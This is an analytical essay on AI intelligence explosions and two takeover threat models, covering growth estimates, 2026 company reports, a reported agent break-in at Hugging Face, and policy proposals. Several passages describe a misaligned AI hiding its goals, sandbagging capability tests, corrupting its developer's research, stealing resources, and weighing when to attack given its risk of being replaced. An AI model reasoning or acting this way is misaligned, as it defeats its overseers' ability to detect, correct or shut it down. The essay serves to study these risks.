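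In practice, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI that earns money can pay for more. At that rate, the cap in the example would rise about elevenfold a year. That would still be fast progress, but it would last only as long as new chip factories and power stations kept up.

### Arguments that returns diminish

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that claims of explosive growth need strong evidence, and that the evidence favours diminishing returns. Computer chips are one of his examples. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

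This shows that ideas became harder to find, but not that a feedback loop would fade. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with nearly five doublings of the transistor count, so a/b in the model was nearly 5, even though each doubling of the count took more work than the last. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates for AI software are much lower.

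Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess. Whether the gains are linear may depend on how they are measured. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the Elo scale in chess is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale measures how useful an advantage is outside the game, so chess gives little support to either side.

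*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses Bostrom's equation to argue against him. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the AI more intelligent) increases in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the extra effort the AI puts in. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Recalcitrance could increase because an AI makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one.

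Benthall supports this with an analysis of prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. An AI that reasons by Bayes' rule could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better assumptions, but Benthall says it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
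- It could get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that an AI can't easily become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, and that concern about AI should focus more on access to data.

These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that AI is close to them. Perfect Bayesian reasoning is so far out of reach that better approximations could bring large gains for a long time. Human researchers also improve the starting assumptions in practice, by trying new designs and keeping the ones that learn well, and AIs could do the same. His point about data is stronger, at least for subjects such as biology, where AI would have to wait for experiments. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive.

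### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's researchers have tried to estimate how large an intelligence explosion would be if AI improved only its software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research might well produce such an explosion. In a second report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

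On these figures, a software explosion would probably be dramatic but limited. The estimates are based on the researchers' judgements about returns to research and the remaining room for improvement, and they apply only after AI has completely automated the research. On whether AI progress will speed up soon, Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that annual growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave a median of 8 per cent.

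### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic chose this measure and used its own models to rate the work.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures, also reported by the companies themselves. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

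These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research advances. An AI can write long programs that people would have kept short, or run experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. By Anthropic's count, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its technical staff guessed that their own productivity had risen roughly fourfold, and technical workers in a METR survey guessed that theirs had risen 1.4-fold to twofold.

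AI has also improved at choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. But human researchers still set the general direction and make the most important decisions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

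The best sign of a faster pace comes from a METR report described by Pistillo and colleagues. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI working inside the company had probably contributed. This does not show that AI caused the whole increase, or that the pace also doubled on tasks with no clear measure of success. Anthropic said it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it had not yet claimed to meet it.

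Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. By their figures, developers have to improve their algorithms by about 15 per cent to raise a model's score by one point, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than that for the loop to keep accelerating. If the gain is smaller, the effect shrinks with each round.

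Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If its staff became four times as productive over that period, the productivity gain per point was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent would have required them to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the loop was probably not yet strong enough. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the recent gain could be higher than the 9 per cent average. In its July note, METR called the calibration very loose and said the authors could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

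Chan and colleagues are more worried, partly because their 17-month calculation begins after AI has automated all AI research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop when people still do much of the work. Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group agrees that AI has not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but expects the gap to narrow and says the possibility of full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously.

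Companies have a strong reason to keep automating. According to Anthropic, when Claude works with the company's staff, it is waiting for a person to respond about 80 per cent of the time. By Amdahl's law, removing the wait could make those sessions up to five times as fast. It would also give people fewer chances to notice mistakes.

### Fast improvement and unlimited improvement

In the first case of the growth model, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 19 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely good before the end of the second year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Such a model can still describe the early part of an explosion well, just as an exponential model can describe the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

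Ord gives one reason why self-improving AI would fail to reach infinity by a certain date. Each trip round the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, because an AI has to design a better AI, train it and put it to work. The loop would have to run infinitely many times before that date, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. If it can't fall below one second, no finite period contains enough generations, however large each improvement is.

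The limit could matter early. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more, and in the first case, the third doubling already takes less time than that. AI researchers might keep up the pace by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, or by making training faster. No one knows how much either method could help.

Ord thinks an explosion might therefore go through several phases. At first, AI takes over more of the research and the growth rate climbs. Once the time between generations of AI stops shrinking, growth continues at a high but steady percentage rate. Finally, improvement levels off as the AI approaches a ceiling. Chan and colleagues also accept that returns must eventually fall too low for further acceleration, because computation and physics set limits.

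Several things could limit how far AI can improve itself. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since it would still need experiments and might face chaotic systems that it could not predict. But an intelligence explosion might stop long before it produced a perfect reasoner. It could stop at the best possible program for today's type of chip, or the best possible neural network, even if a better type of chip or a kind of AI that nobody has invented would allow far more. An AI could also lack the data to learn certain skills, or become too complicated for its own researchers to improve.

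Even a low limit on software improvement would allow very large gains. If software became 1,000 times more efficient and then stopped improving, computers that could once run 150,000 copies of Llama 3.1 could run 150 million copies of equal ability. In the model's first case, that improvement would take about 18 months. With a 30-fold limit, the same computers could run 4.5 million copies. Developers could instead use the gain to make each copy more capable, though nobody knows how much more intelligent a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would make them.

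AI could also improve very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help an AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities. The researchers think these are more likely to accelerate first, along with skills such as mathematics and programming, in which an AI can quickly check its own work. An explosion that ended at this stage could leave an AI far better than people at breaking into computers but still dependent on people to run a laboratory or a power station.

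## Two threat models compared

The two threat models differ on whether AI can threaten people while it still depends on them. In the bounded-capability model, AI systems become dangerous while a lack of money, equipment, time and knowledge still limits what they can do. In the rapid self-improvement model, the danger comes from a superintelligence that emerges soon after human-level AI and is too capable for anyone to resist.

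The bounded model has no standard account. It combines Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could defeat humans by force of numbers, Lermen's picture of a world where people have already given AI control of armies and laboratories, and the possibility that people lose control gradually. MIRI's essay *The Problem* provides such an account for the rapid model. The institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

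### The ability MIRI assumes

MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Such a nation would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, so even the rapid model describes an AI with limits. The rapid model differs from the bounded model in how far those limits exceed human abilities and how soon an AI reaches them.

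At 10,000 times human speed, a week allows about 190 years of thinking. MIRI rounds this to 200 and first counts all of it as scientific progress, but then concedes that new technologies often need tests, which would not speed up as much. By Amdahl's law, if tests that nobody can shorten take up 1 per cent of a research programme, the programme runs about 99 times faster, and each week brings roughly two years of progress. If they take up 10 per cent, each week brings only ten weeks of progress. A nation that kept up even this lower rate for a year would make ten years of progress while its rivals made one, which could still decide a war.

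MIRI replies that clever designers need fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day, while the builders of space probes plan carefully and run simulations, because each real test is slow and expensive. A superintelligence could approach every project the way the probe builders do. It could also favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which can be tested faster than anything on a human scale.

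But space probes rely on well-understood physics and mostly familiar parts, and some still fail despite careful planning. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used pounds of force where another expected newtons. In biology, scientists have measured far fewer of the quantities a designer would need, so planning could replace fewer tests.

MIRI also expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. It cites Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Commenters on the essay replied that chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human standard to far beyond it, and that Go programs took about eight years, counting from the first ones that could play reasonably well. One commenter defended the basic argument but agreed that the essay had exaggerated. The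 slower timelines are the better comparison, because human-level AI, as the term is used here, starts at the level of a capable person, not a world champion.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) set out the rapid model as a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. For a catastrophe to occur, six conditions must all hold. Three concern ability. Self-improvement has to be able to produce a superintelligence, people have to build an AI that can start the process, and containment has to fail. The other three concern goals. People have to fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI has to fail to make them safe itself, and it has to be undeterred from acting on them.

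The tree gives no probabilities. In it, the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage if containment fails, with no further condition for obtaining the money and factories or running the experiments it would need. Ball expects it to fail at those steps. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the idea, that losing control of the future is not in itself a catastrophe, so the tree leaves out peaceful disempowerment.

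### The models side by side

| | Bounded capability | Rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at which danger begins | For takeover, roughly human-level skills in a great many copies; less for local damage or for helping someone to make a weapon | Far beyond human ability; MIRI's minimum is a small nation of brilliant scientists at 10,000 times human speed |
| Time between human-level AI and danger | None for some harms; years or decades for those that need robots and factories | Short, perhaps months to a couple of years |
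| Number of AI systems | Thousands to many millions of copies, from one or several developers | One system is enough, though it may run many copies |
| Failed attempts first? | Likely, unless the systems wait until they are strong enough | Unlikely, because the AI hides its abilities until it can win |
| Dependence on human infrastructure | Lasting, for electricity, chips, repairs and physical work | Heavy at first, but short-lived once the AI can build its own |
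| What defenders can do | Restrict access, watch for misbehaviour, repair damage and use other AI systems | Prevent the AI from being built or make its goals safe beforehand; very little afterwards |

### Two years with the same AI

Suppose a developer has trained an AI with the skills of a capable professional in every kind of remote work, and can run a million copies of it. The AI has goals its developer did not intend, and it hides them.

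In the rapid model, the developer puts most of the copies to work on AI research because it fears a rival will do so first. A nation of a million people who think 10,000 times as fast as normal does as much thinking as 10 billion people at normal speed. To match that on the same computers, the copies need software that is 10,000 times as efficient. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 18 and a half months in the fastest case of the growth model described earlier.

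After a year, the software is only about 13 times as efficient as at the start, and the staff may think they still have plenty of time, but the remaining gain, almost 800-fold, takes just another six and a half months. Throughout this period, the AI behaves well and helps to train its successors, while people understand less and less of the research. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, so people might notice nothing until shortly before the end of the second year.

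This calculation covers only the total amount of thinking. Running more copies doesn't make any single copy think faster. That would take different hardware or a different design. The AI would also have to turn its ideas into weapons or machines within the few months that remain.

In the bounded model, the copies also do AI research, but good ideas become harder to find. Even in the slowest case of the growth model, the same computers do about 12 times as much work after two years. If the developer's computing power also grows as fast as the world's total, it becomes about 11 times as large. Together, these gains would allow roughly 130 million copies, close to the population Karnofsky had in mind.

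The physical world would have changed much less. The number of industrial robots would have risen by about a fifth at its recent rate of growth, and a power line begun in the first month would probably still be unfinished. People would still run the power stations and repair the computers. Some copies would probably have stolen money or tried to hide on other companies' servers, and people would have caught a few of them. By the end of the second year, an AI like this could probably do serious damage, but it could take over only if many people helped it or had already given it control.

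The two models can also describe successive stages of the same course of development. If research became neither easier nor harder as the software improved, the 10,000-fold gain would take about five years. A slow start can therefore still end in overwhelming ability, and people who had watched a limited AI for two years could wrongly conclude that its limits were permanent.

A human-level AI could also lead to a misaligned superintelligence. Even if it can't conquer a country, it might corrupt the research of the company that runs it, because it already does much of that work. If it trained its successors to share its goals, a misaligned AI would be directing any later intelligence explosion from the start. The decisive act might then require only human-level skill and happen long before the AI had the power to rule anyone. Cotra fears a version of this, a hidden operation inside an AI company.

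### Whether bounded AI would give warning

Some commenters on MIRI's essay object mainly that it leaves out the years people may spend with human-level AI. They argue that the danger would become obvious during this period, and that researchers could study misaligned systems still weak enough to control and use AI to work on safety. One critic estimated, from personal judgment and not a calculation, that a three-year period would make a takeover about a third as likely.

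A defender of the essay compared the problem to raising a dragon. No matter how much its keepers learn from the baby, or how slowly it grows, the first real test comes when it is strong enough to burn down the city. The comparison shows that some step must go untested, but not that the step will probably fail, which depends on how much changes as the dragon grows. What the keepers learned from the baby would help least if it had behaved well only because it was small.

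The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that limited AI can reveal a danger early, since the agents did little to avoid discovery. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the incident as one of two reasons for stronger safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the agents' activity, and its new monitoring system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when they had broken in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the system on an attack it already understood.

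People might also mistake an early attempt for an ordinary fault. MIRI notes that the first AIs to cross a dangerous threshold, such as trying to deceive their testers, are usually bad at the new skill, so some observers conclude that the behaviour is harmless. This mistake is more likely because real attempts are rare. Suppose a company records 1,000 strange incidents a month, one of which is part of a deliberate plan. If its investigators recognise a deliberate act 90 per cent of the time and mistake an ordinary fault for a deliberate act 1 per cent of the time, they would have about 11 false alarms for every real one. After a few months they might stop taking alarms seriously.

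Attempts to correct the behaviour could hide the danger without removing it. MIRI argues that if developers reject every candidate AI whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with AIs whose dangerous reasoning no longer shows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the related difficulty that a model that intends to cheat is harder to monitor if it doesn't write that intention down.

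Competition with other AIs could produce warnings of a different kind, by giving a weak AI a reason to act before it is ready. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of success if it attacks now and a 40 per cent chance if it survives to attack in two years, but each month there is a 10 per cent chance that its developer replaces it with a model that has other goals. It then has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting two years, so waiting gives it only about a 3 per cent chance of success, and attacking now is the better choice. If the monthly chance of replacement is 5 per cent, waiting is better because it gives the AI about a 12 per cent chance of success.

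Companies that replace their models often may therefore provoke early, clumsy attempts, while a slower pace would give an AI more reason to wait. This is a drawback of slowing down, though probably a small one compared with the benefit of extra time for research. The drawback disappears if each new model inherits the old one's goals, because the old model then loses nothing by being replaced.

### What each model recommends

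MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. It thinks a ban by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, because any other country could still build the AI that kills everyone. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch". Governments would track the necessary hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who could order a shutdown.

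This follows from the rapid model, in which defenders have no second chance. It would require a great deal from governments that don't trust one another, and the losses from it would be very large if the danger turned out to be small or slow. The off switch on its own is easier to defend. MIRI points out that it would also help in lesser accidents, such as AI systems flooding the internet with traffic, so people who accept only the bounded model have a reason to want it too.

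Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its exact form. Examples include hospitals that can work without a particular AI system and power companies that can quickly restore a damaged network. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few developers, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their approach suits a world in which harm comes in many separate episodes, but it offers little if society cannot recover from the first serious failure.

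Ball, who rejects bans on AI development, favours measures against misuse. For example, checks on who orders dangerous biological materials would hinder both a terrorist advised by an AI and an AI looking for human helpers. They would do less to stop an AI that already ran a laboratory with its owner's approval.

Barrett and Baum list further measures within the rapid model, including review boards for risky projects, restrictions built into the AI, and AIs that restrain other AIs. They also describe how these measures could fail. For instance, a national board can't review research abroad and may miss a secret project at home. Most of these measures would be at least as useful against bounded AI, which is easier to restrain.

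### Capability thresholds

AI companies have adopted a policy between a ban and unrestricted development. They name abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. The dangerous abilities they name are usually limited. According to MIRI, Anthropic has tied one of its higher safety levels to AI that could copy itself, gather resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down, none of which requires superintelligence.

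In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, the company had begun to revise the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

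By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before release to customers. It had also begun using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says it trains its leading models without live internet access and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. These changes are substantial, but the company makes most of the judgements itself.

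On 30 November, the heads of both companies asked for industry-wide limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require independent testing and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still called a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

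Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if safety had not improved enough. WPXI reported that Amodei called this a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the two-year scenario, however, six weeks is only about 8 per cent of the time the fastest case takes to reach MIRI's minimum. A delay this long would matter mainly if the company already knew what it needed to fix.

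In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and co-author Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the models.

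In this proposal, the danger is the size of AI's advantage over people, which is close to Lermen's view. This advantage is hard to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

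Perplexity also describes a single model, so a million copies and 130 million copies would get the same score, although the larger group is far more dangerous by Karnofsky's argument. A threshold meant to cover both threat models would have to account for the number of copies, their speed and their access to the physical world, as well as their intelligence.

Thresholds also depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. It is reasonable to expect this of tests on a bounded AI that makes mistakes. But an AI of the kind MIRI describes would do badly on purpose if a good result led to tighter controls, and would cross the threshold undetected.

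### The effect of having time

One of Lermen's readers worried that arguing from bounded danger makes people much more tolerant of continued AI development without any limit. People who expect dangerous AI well before superintelligence, and don't expect superintelligence to appear suddenly, tend to assume they will have time to adapt. What happens 20 years after the first dangerous systems then seems less urgent to them, because they expect people to have shaped it by then.

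The worry is plausible, and Ball's position is an example, since he accepts that AI may cause catastrophes but opposes bans. But a belief's effect on policy is not evidence that the belief is false. If people will have decades to adapt, they have less reason to halt development now, and more tolerance would be partly justified. Exaggerating the speed of AI progress to keep people alarmed would also lose their trust if the predicted explosion didn't happen on time.

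People can also favour continued development for reasons that have little to do with thinking there is time. Amodei calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" but rejects a pause because of AI's benefits, the threat from authoritarian states and his belief that people can build AI safely. OpenAI's leaders cite the advantages of competition, although NDTV Profit reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

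The reader's point is strongest against the assumption that people will use the extra time well. MIRI expects the economy to depend more and more on AI, making a shutdown more disruptive every year. A government that postpones limits until a bounded AI has caused a serious accident may by then need that AI to run its hospitals and power stations. It would have more evidence of the danger than it has now, but fewer ways to respond without disrupting those services.
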